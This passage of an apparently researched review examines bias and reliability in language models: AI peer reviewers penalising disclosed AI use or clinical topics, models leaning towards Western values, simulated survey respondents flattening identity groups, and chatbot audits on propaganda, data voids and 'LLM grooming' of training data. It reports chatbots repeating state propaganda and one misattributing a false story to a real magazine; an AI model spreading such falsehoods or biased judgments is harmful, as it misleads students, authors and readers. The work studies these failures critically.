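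Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports no effect of author affiliation. Two open-weight models reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, with the authors listed at prestigious universities, listed at invented obscure ones, or hidden. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.44 for the prestigious affiliations and 7.38 for the obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. These gaps are about 0.8% and 0.7%, roughly the same as the ones Howell and colleagues found significant, so the two studies differ mainly in whether they count a gap of this size as an effect.

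Alharbi also compared the models with the conference's human reviewers, who gave average scores of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. When the models saw only the text, their averages for all three groups were between 7.0 and 7.2. If a venue ranked papers by scores this close together, even an extra 0.05 points for a famous university could change a paper's rank. The models also found only 12% of the errors that Alharbi had planted in the papers.

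A blunter cue has a larger effect. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), a sentence saying that a paper came from a "world-leading lab" raised scores by an average of 0.25 points. That sentence is itself a claim about quality, though, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model would treat an ordinary affiliation. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that journal prestige had 5.7 times as much weight as institutional prestige when models rated researchers. The study compared *Nature* with a peripheral open-access journal, so the ratio would probably be lower for more ordinary journals.

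None of these experiments had people judge the same papers under the same changed affiliations. Human reviewers respond to prestige. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors at top-ranked institutions. But without a matched comparison, nobody can say whether a model would add to the human bias or reduce it.

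*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers' biases vary, while models trained on similar data are likely to share theirs. This argument is strongest when one model reviews every paper, because no reviewer with a different bias can offset the model's.

### When a small penalty changes a decision

The most recent experiment tests a different cue, the statement in which authors disclose their use of AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only this statement in 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then rated the papers from 0 to 10.

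Leysen and colleagues found that a statement disclosing AI help with writing had no significant effect on any reviewer's ratings. Disclosing help with code or research also had no significant effect on the four reviewers tested on those statements. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, Argon's ratings fell by 0.48 points and Sonnet's by 0.19 (without a written review). All six reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Each level of AI use had only one wording, so the lower ratings may be due to a particular phrase.

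Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers. One accepted paper at a time disclosed the use of an agent. Reviewing a paper again can itself change the decision, so they counted only rejections beyond those expected from repeat reviewing. Argon rejected an extra 16 percentage points of these papers and Sonnet an extra 18, although Sonnet's average penalty was less than half of Argon's. The number of extra rejections depends on how many papers score just above the acceptance threshold and how consistently the reviewer separates them. The average penalty alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a 1% prestige penalty would have a negligible or considerable effect on real decisions.

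The six AI reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. Authors' chances of acceptance may therefore depend more on which model a venue uses than on their university. Human reviewers were inconsistent too in a 2021 experiment that Leysen and colleagues cite, where two committees reviewed the same 882 conference papers and each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

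### Do models prefer some topics?

A paired-prompt test for disciplinary bias is hard to build because changing a paper's topic, unlike changing its author's name, makes it a different paper. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) instead looked for patterns in the scores that two language models gave to 73,489 real articles from 15 health and life-science journals published by MDPI. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored each article for originality, rigour and significance on the REF's scale from 1 to 4, five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text.

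Thelwall split the articles at the median score and checked, for every word, whether it appeared in a larger share of one half than of the other. Let *h* be the word's share in the higher-scoring half and *l* its share in the lower-scoring half, *p* its share overall, and *n* the number of articles in each half. The test statistic is

χ² = (*h* − *l*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*) × 2/*n*)

For "virus", *h* is 0.087 and *l* is 0.032, which gives a χ² of about 970, well above the 3.84 needed for significance in a single test. Thelwall used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false positives from testing thousands of words. The table shows some results for GPT-OSS, based on titles and abstracts.

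| Word | Higher-scoring half (%) | Lower-scoring half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5 | 39.1 |
| cells | 18.1 | 11.0 |
| genes | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| virus | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| patients | 24.1 | 30.7 |
| objectives | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| questionnaire | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| students | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Molecular research scored well, and research on people scored badly, especially surveys. Articles that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia also tended to score low. But some journals may be more selective than others, and if *Viruses* accepts better papers than *Healthcare*, articles about viruses should score higher. Thelwall therefore repeated the test within each journal. The word "patients" was still linked to low scores in six journals and "students" in three, while "genes" was linked to high scores in four. "Viruses" was linked to high scores in only two, and "cells" to high scores in two journals and low scores in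 two others. Differences between journals therefore do not fully explain the preference for molecular over clinical topics, but the preference is less uniform than it appears in the combined table.

The strongest pattern was in style. Abstracts with "we", often in phrases such as "here we show", scored higher in 11 of the 15 journals. Those with headings such as "objectives" and "methods", or with many uses of "was" and "were", scored lower. The AI may be biased towards confident writing, or better researchers may write that way. Scoring the same abstracts rewritten in both styles would help to separate these explanations, and changing an abstract's style is much easier than changing its topic.

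### What two disagreeing models prove

A lower score for surveys does not prove bias, because the surveys in these journals may be weaker. Thelwall defines bias as a systematic departure from the correct score, which could be the average of a large group of experts, and the study had no expert scores. It can still establish something by comparing the two models. For any topic,

GPT-OSS's score − Gemma's score = (quality + GPT-OSS's bias) − (quality + Gemma's bias)

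Quality cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two models' biases. If that difference varies by topic, at least one model's bias does too. The difference did vary, with GPT-OSS giving relatively higher scores to research on viruses and genomes and to abstracts that mentioned China, and Gemma to machine learning and randomised trials.

If GPT-OSS scores virus papers 0.4 points above machine-learning papers and Gemma scores the two equally, at least one model is biased, but the scores alone don't show which. Only Gemma is biased if the true gap is 0.4, and only GPT-OSS is biased if there is no gap. If the true gap is 0.2, GPT-OSS overvalues virus papers and Gemma undervalues them, and if it is 0.8, both models undervalue them.

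Gemma's higher overall scores would not produce this result alone, because the test identifies articles with an unusually large or small difference between the two models' scores. GPT-OSS's wider spread of scores might produce it. Its journal averages vary about a quarter more than Gemma's, so topics that both models rate highly would be further above average in GPT-OSS's scores. Gemma's average for the journal *Viruses* is 0.15 points above its overall average. The wider spread would increase that to about 0.19, but GPT-OSS's figure is 0.23, so something else probably contributes.

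The argument does not cover preferences the models share, because a bias common to both would cancel out along with quality. Both models, for example, gave low scores to articles with questionnaires and hospital patients. These shared preferences may matter most in practice, because a funder could not correct them by averaging the two models' scores. Thelwall warns that using such scores to choose job candidates or grants could lead to fewer survey researchers and more virus researchers.

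GPT-OSS and Gemma both gave articles about patients relatively lower scores when they read the full text than when they read the abstract. An article's true quality is the same either way, so the scores from at least one of the two inputs must be biased.

Expert scores for a sample of articles in each topic would show which model departs from expert opinion, in which direction and by how much. They would not show whether the experts are right, which is also a problem in essay grading. Thelwall cites an earlier study of 122,331 articles from the 2021 REF, in which experts also tended to score first-person writing higher and seemed to score education and qualitative research lower. A model that does the same may be reproducing a human prejudice or recognising a real difference in quality. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) suggests one way to look for prejudice in the reviews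 themselves, which is to compare their criticisms with what the paper set out to do. For example, a reviewer who faults a study of Nepali for not covering English is objecting to its topic rather than its quality.

### Qualitative research and the humanities

There is little evidence on whether models undervalue qualitative research, and what exists is mixed. In a study of tourism research that Thelwall cites, ChatGPT-4o mini scored articles with advanced statistics higher and those with surveys lower, but the study had no human scores for comparison, and surveys are usually quantitative. In Thelwall's own data, words typical of qualitative work, such as "interviews", "semi-structured" and "thematic", were each linked to higher GPT-OSS scores in one journal. Thelwall also cites work in sociology showing that a non-neutral prompt can make a model favour one school of thought over another.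 A fair test would have experts in both qualitative and quantitative methods score the same studies as the model, with a prompt that doesn't describe good research in the terms of either.

The evidence is thinner still for the humanities, since none of the experiments described here includes history, literature or philosophy. The nearest finding comes from the sciences. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from *Nature* journals, and lists ignorance of a field's norms among the weaknesses of AI reviewers. A model that judges papers by their hypothesis and sample size might well misjudge a close reading of a poem, but nobody has measured how often this happens. Humanities scholars were among the strongest opponents of using AI in the REF, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF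 2029* (2025).

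## Comparisons with people from different cultures

A test that changes only the user's identity can miss a cultural bias. A chatbot could give users in Lagos and Los Angeles the same advice and still base it on Californian values. To detect this, auditors need to know what people in each place think, or how they write without AI.

### Measuring distance from a country

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. Auditors put its questions to a model and measure how far the model's answers are from those of people in each country.

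In an invented example, a model and the people surveyed respond to two statements on a four-point scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The model answers 4 to "Men have more right to a job than women" and 2 to "Children should always obey their parents". On each statement, a person's distance from the model is the gap between their answers divided by 3, the largest possible gap.

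| Country and statement | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Model | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, jobs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 4 | 0.33 |
| A, obedience | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
| B, jobs | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| B, obedience | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2 | 0.25 |

For country B and jobs, the calculation is (0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1)/3, or 0.67. Averaging the two statements gives 0.27 for country A and 0.46 for country B, so the model is closer to A.

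The distance also depends on how much people in a country disagree. If their answers were spread evenly over the four options, a model that chose 2 or 3 would have a distance of 0.33, and one that chose 1 or 4 would have a distance of 0.50. A model can therefore score well by choosing the middle options.

### The Western lean, then and now

In the best-known early study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five GPT models on a map instead of calculating a single distance. They had the models answer ten survey questions and condensed the answers into two scores, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

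Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a given country cut the average distance between its answers and local people's answers from 2.42 to 1.57. The instruction improved the match for 71% of countries. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland.

Later models show a similar lean. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a different survey to compare eight models, including GPT-5, with six countries. Most models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. Naming a country moved seven of the eight closer to it, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

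A model's exact position on the map is much harder to determine. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the mapping with 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten were on the self-expression side. But changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

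Nguyen and Ahmad also found that variation from wording and chance exceeded the variation between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This undermines claims that one model is more Western than another. It is less damaging to the finding that models lean the same way, which has appeared with different models and surveys.

### Asking in Hindi or naming India

A student in India might hope to get less American answers by writing in Hindi. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared writing in a local language with three ways of naming a country, using 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each prompt moved the model's answers to those of local people, compared with a plain English prompt. Negative numbers mean the prompt moved them further away.

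| Model | Local language only | "I am from India" | "Answer as if you are from India" | "How would someone from India answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Switching language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three ways of naming the country. GPT-5.4's distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But this tests whether a model can predict what Indians would say, not whether it would take their values into account when an Indian student asked for help.

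Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached a more favourable conclusion about language, finding that using a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. However, this count includes very small improvements. When GPT-5 was told to answer as someone from China, switching from English to Chinese raised its score only from 0.895 to 0.898, where 1 is a perfect match. Without that instruction, Chinese raised the score from 0.835 to 0.860, still below the 0.895 achieved in English with the instruction.

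The two studies also used different answer formats. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer to each question, while Liu and colleagues asked for the percentage for each option. Asking for percentages is close to asking for a prediction of how a population would answer, which may explain part of the conflict.

A language's slant can also vary by topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in 16 languages, found that the difference between two languages could shrink or reverse when the topic changed.

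### What a national average hides

People in the same country disagree, so a model could match a country's average views and still differ from many of its citizens. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 individuals in the European Social Survey, and scored each person's agreement with each model from 0 to 1.

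Agreement with the models was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with an average gap of 0.090. Protestants agreed more than Muslims did, by 0.051, and the people most comfortable with their household income agreed more than the least comfortable, by 0.039. Agreement also rose with education.

Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in agreement, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics raised this to 43% at most. More than half of the variation remained unexplained, so an AI tutor adjusted to the average Bulgarian would still suit many Bulgarians badly.

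Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large agreed with people most, but their scores also call for caution because both models tended to choose the middle of the scale. As in the invented example, middle answers can bring a model closer to a divided population without reflecting anyone's views particularly well.

### From survey answers to advice

Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in ordinary conversations. A 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, supports their caution, reporting that values measured by questionnaire often differ from those expressed in open-ended replies.

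*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) came closer to real use. Three models advised users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with local survey scores converted to the same scale. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. It was 1.85 points more individualist in Nigeria and 0.43 points less in Japan.

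These averages depend on a doubtful conversion, because a 4 from an AI judge may not mean the same as a survey answer rescaled to 4. The paper attributes the result for Japan to outdated stereotypes. But Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so even a model that gave everyone the same advice could seem too collectivist there and too individualist in Nigeria.

The differences between topics are more useful for judging what a survey can predict. The models were about 1.8 points more individualist than the local scores on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage, but 0.26 points more deferential on challenging a manager. A single position on a cultural map would therefore not predict both kinds of advice well.

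None of these studies tested tutoring, which resembles a survey even less. A model whose survey answers place little value on obedience may explain photosynthesis well to a pupil whose parents value obedience highly. The difference is more likely to matter in a lesson on family life, or in feedback on an essay about duty. To check, researchers could have local teachers rate lessons from several models and see whether the models closest to the country's survey answers get higher ratings.

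### Models in place of survey respondents

Some social scientists use models as respondents, a method known as silicon sampling. They give a model a profile, such as a 45-year-old woman in Ohio, and record its answers as if she had given them. Nguyen and Ahmad trace the method to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns of answers from a US election survey.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models asked to answer as a member of a group resemble what members of that group say about themselves. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the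 models' answers resembled more.

One question was what it is like to have a certain identity in America. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In an answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision expressed regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The effect did not appear in labelling tasks, such as explaining whether a message was toxic.

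Wang and colleagues think the cause is that online text rarely identifies its author's group, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Replacing "Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black participants had written, though not all the way.

The models' answers also varied too little. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of five answer categories. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before it matched the variety of human answers on most measures. Wang and colleagues expect newer models trained in the same way to share these faults. They ran their tests in mid-2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

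### Why matching averages is not enough

When simulated respondents vary too little, small differences between groups look large. Suppose two groups differ by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation is 1.2 among real people but 0.4 among simulated ones. The standardised difference is 0.25 in the real survey and 0.75 in the simulation, although each group's average is the same in both. With the same sample size, the simulation's margin of error would also be a third of what it should be.

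A model can also get the relations between answers wrong. If 60% of people trust teachers, 60% support higher school spending, and the two opinions are unrelated, then 36% of people hold both. A model could match both 60% figures but give both opinions to the same simulated people, and a sociologist using its answers would then find a perfect correlation where none exists.

Nguyen and Ahmad report that researchers have found both kinds of error. Abdurahman and colleagues reported that when models are used in place of people in psychology, their answers vary too little and fail to reproduce the relations between measures seen in people. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers can match a population's averages and still be unreliable for statistical inference.

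Defenders of the method also set conditions for accepting simulated samples. Argyle and colleagues require, among other things, that the samples reproduce the relations between opinions, background and behaviour found in human data. The results from Abdurahman and colleagues do not meet this condition. Another condition is that a prompt can reliably make a model take on a given perspective. Khan and colleagues tested this with five models and found that even optimised prompts produced erratic answers unlike those of people.

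Wang and colleagues see a better case for simulated answers when they supplement human ones, as in a pilot study, or when the questions could distress participants. Researchers who only want a wide range of reactions to a draft questionnaire don't need to simulate race or gender. Random personal details produced at least as wide a range for most of the models, and star signs did well for one model.

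A model could also pass a test based on an old survey because it has memorized the results. Wightman and colleagues warn that the World Values Survey's questions and published results were probably in models' training data. A stricter test would put new questions to both the model and a sample of people from each group, then compare the spread and correlations of their answers as well as the averages.

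### Writing with AI suggestions

A model's cultural defaults can also affect people's own writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, got short suggestions from GPT-4o, similar to email autocomplete.

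The researchers turned each text into an embedding and measured how similar the Indian and American texts were. The average similarity was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. They also trained a simple program to guess the writer's country, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, which didn't mention food or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

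Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. AI moved the Indians' writing towards the Americans' unassisted style (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved the Americans' writing towards the Indians' (*d* = 0.12). Grammar fixes did not explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. The content also changed. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described the worship and rituals, while those with AI wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

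The evidence for a shift is reasonable, but weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The main similarity test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people. Indians also took more of their text from the AI (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which may be why their writing shifted more. Texts became more alike within each country too, so some of the shift may be towards bland writing rather than American writing. A third group, with suggestions from a model told that the writer was Indian, would help to separate these two effects.

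There is little sign that the suggestions changed people's preferences. The AI's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but almost the same share of Indians chose it with AI (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24).

The paper also concludes that AI sped up Americans more than Indians, but its timing data don't show this. AI cut the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans, and the two reductions did not differ significantly. The American advantage appears only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts four suggestions and the other five, they score 0.10 and 0.08 even though they are equally fast. Indians accepted more suggestions, so this measure would put them behind even if both groups had gained equally.

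The participants were adults paid to write a few sentences, not students working on an essay over several days. A student has more time to reject suggestions but may also have a less settled style. The experiment also ended with the last task, so it didn't test whether anyone's writing changed afterwards. To find out, researchers could give some students AI suggestions for a term and others none, then compare what both groups write without AI a few months later.

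## Tests with false claims and unreliable sources

Many of the questions students ask have right answers, unlike survey questions about values. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. A pupil who has seen their version may ask a chatbot why Ukraine bombed the monastery. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. All six chatbots rejected the premise of that question, but they did less well on some other false claims.

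### How a false-claim test works

An auditor starts with claims that fact-checkers have already shown to be false, and asks about each in up to three ways. For the false claim that Ukraine bombed a monastery, the auditor can ask neutrally whether it did, ask a leading question about why it did, or request a news article reporting the bombing, as a propagandist might. The auditor then records whether the AI corrects the claim, repeats it or declines to answer.

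Some answers fit none of these categories. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR counted such "muddled" answers as failures. An auditor who accepted any caveat as a correction would report a lower error rate for the same answers.

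The evidence of bias is in the gaps between error rates for different languages or topics, which a low overall rate can hide. Suppose a chatbot repeats the false claim in 45 of 900 answers in English and 40 of 100 in Hausa. Its error rate is 5% in English and 40% in Hausa, but only 8.5% overall. If 35 of the 40 Hausa errors came from 50 questions about vaccines, the rate for those questions would be 70%.

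A chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score on a test that uses only false claims. Auditors could prevent this by including surprising claims that are true. The tests by NewsGuard and NPR did not include any.

### NewsGuard's audits

*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as more of the chatbots began to search the web. The share they answered correctly therefore also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the error rate rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%, rather than nearly doubling.

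The claims change each time, so a different rate may only mean that the new claims were harder. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that the chatbots repeated false claims in 94 of 330 answers, or 28%, in June 2025. They most often repeated the claim that flight data showed a Chinese military plane entering Iran. Reliable outlets, including *The Telegraph*, had carried the story, so a careful student could have made the same mistake. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, when the systems included ChatGPT-5.2.

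Two of the audits compared languages. NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) reports these failure rates across ten chatbots: 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in German and English, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. According to the announcement, chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English, but they failed more often in English than in Italian or French. In its monthly reports that year, NewsGuard also counted non-answers as failures. If it did so here, the rates do not show how often the chatbots repeated a false claim.

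The more recent comparison avoids that problem. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China, five of them about Taiwan and five about the West. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated the claims in response to neutral and leading prompts.

| Claims about | English | Mandarin |
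|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 24% | 33% |

The figures for the two topics imply about 32% in Mandarin overall, so one of the published numbers is slightly off. Topic mattered at least as much as language. A student who asked about Taiwan in English was more likely to get a false answer than one who asked about the West in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media rarely cover local news in Taiwan, and that Chinese state media therefore dominate the available sources.

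Results for single chatbots are much less certain, because each gave only 20 of these answers per language. Meta AI's rate was 10% in English (two answers) and 25% in Mandarin (five answers). Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin and three in English. If each were equally likely to do worse in either language, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. All the answers concern the same ten claims, and a different ten might give a different gap. Adding claims would help more than adding chatbots, just as adding essays helps a grading audit more than adding runs.

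It can also be hard to tell which system a result describes. NewsGuard did not publish scores for named chatbots in its regular audits until September 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025), so for a year schools could not use the audits to choose between products. The July 2026 audit names the products but lists Google's as Gemini 2.0. The free version of Gemini already ran on 2.5 Flash in mid-2025, so either NewsGuard tested an old model or the label is out of date.

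NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies to help them reduce false claims, so it has an interest in finding many such claims. That is a good reason to publish every prompt and answer, though it does not make the results wrong.

### What newer chatbots do

NPR's July 2026 experiment had more favourable results. NPR asked six chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question, both in English, about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots corrected the claims about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is a fair point about how often users meet false claims but is less relevant to a student who has just seen one.

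NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines and the AI summaries that appear above search results, which the student might use instead. It counted how often an answer failed to challenge the claim at all, and how often the only relevant links on the first page of search results repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries corrected most of the claims, while Bing's failed to correct most of them.

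Ordinary questions can reveal errors that a test built from viral falsehoods would miss. Fact-checkers at the charity Full Fact asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks, many of them about life in the UK. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But several presented rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied everywhere, so a student in Wales could get an answer that is correct for England but not for Wales.

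### News answers in 14 languages

The largest study of ordinary news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One question was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

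They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

Gemini's poor result came mainly from missing or misleading sources, which affected 72% of its answers. It had the fewest significant problems with general factual accuracy, at 14%, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. Gemini would have been the worst choice for a student who needed a source to cite, but not necessarily for one who only wanted the facts.

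The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of ratings, one for each broadcaster and language. Each set had about 120 answers. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would typically produce a range of about 36% to 54%, so some of the differences are real. Language may not explain them, though, because different journalists rated each set and some may have been stricter. Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and some websites may be harder to search.

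The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages. Bilingual journalists could make the comparison fairer by rating answers in both of their languages. Checking whether an answer contains any link to a source is simpler and needs no judgement. Answers in English were significantly more likely to contain at least one.

The report also gives an example of "different 'facts' for different users". Radio-Canada and the Belgian broadcaster VRT each asked an assistant whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to VRT named the European Union. Because the answers came from different assistants, the difference may have nothing to do with the user's country.

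The assistants seem to be improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. The EBU was still relying on the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Companies have updated their assistants several times since those results.

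### When reliable sources are scarce

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on the pages it finds. Suppose a search in English returns 18 reliable pages about an event and two that repeat a false claim, while the same search in another language returns one reliable page and three that repeat the claim. A chatbot that treats all pages alike will be much more likely to repeat the claim in the second language. Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a *data void*.

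Propagandists can fill such a gap with large numbers of articles. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Their apparent aim is to get this material into the text that models learn from, a tactic known as *LLM grooming*. Because of this threat, the developers of TildeOpen, a language model, filtered the network out of their training data.

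In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate the following month. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times each per location. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. About 30 others linked to the network without supporting the false claim, and four answers cited the network in support of one.

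The choice of prompts probably explains much of the conflict. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false. Their own prompts included three claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and chatbots can correct such claims more easily. They also tested only in English, where reliable coverage is plentiful, so the 5% rate is weak evidence for how chatbots perform in languages with less coverage.

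Almost all the links to the network came from prompts about details that no reliable outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming, because they would expect grooming to affect all kinds of prompts. But a flood of false articles should have its largest effect where no other coverage exists, so the pattern fits both explanations. Lawfare describes data voids as something disinformation can exploit. The study does make it unlikely that the network had changed what chatbots say about well-covered events.

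Later evidence also suggests that the available sources affect how accurately chatbots answer. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were abundant and reliable ones scarce. In the NewsGuard audit, the chatbots cited Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in Mandarin answers but never cited Sputnik in English ones. Neither result proves that the sources caused the errors. An experiment could test this by giving one model the same question with different mixtures of reliable and unreliable pages and measuring how the error rate changes.

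Such an experiment would not reveal what a model had absorbed in training. A study in *Nature* (2026), which Lin and Blachez describe, found that almost a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with phrasing from state-coordinated media. It also found that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Blocking propaganda sites from a chatbot's search results would not remove this slant.

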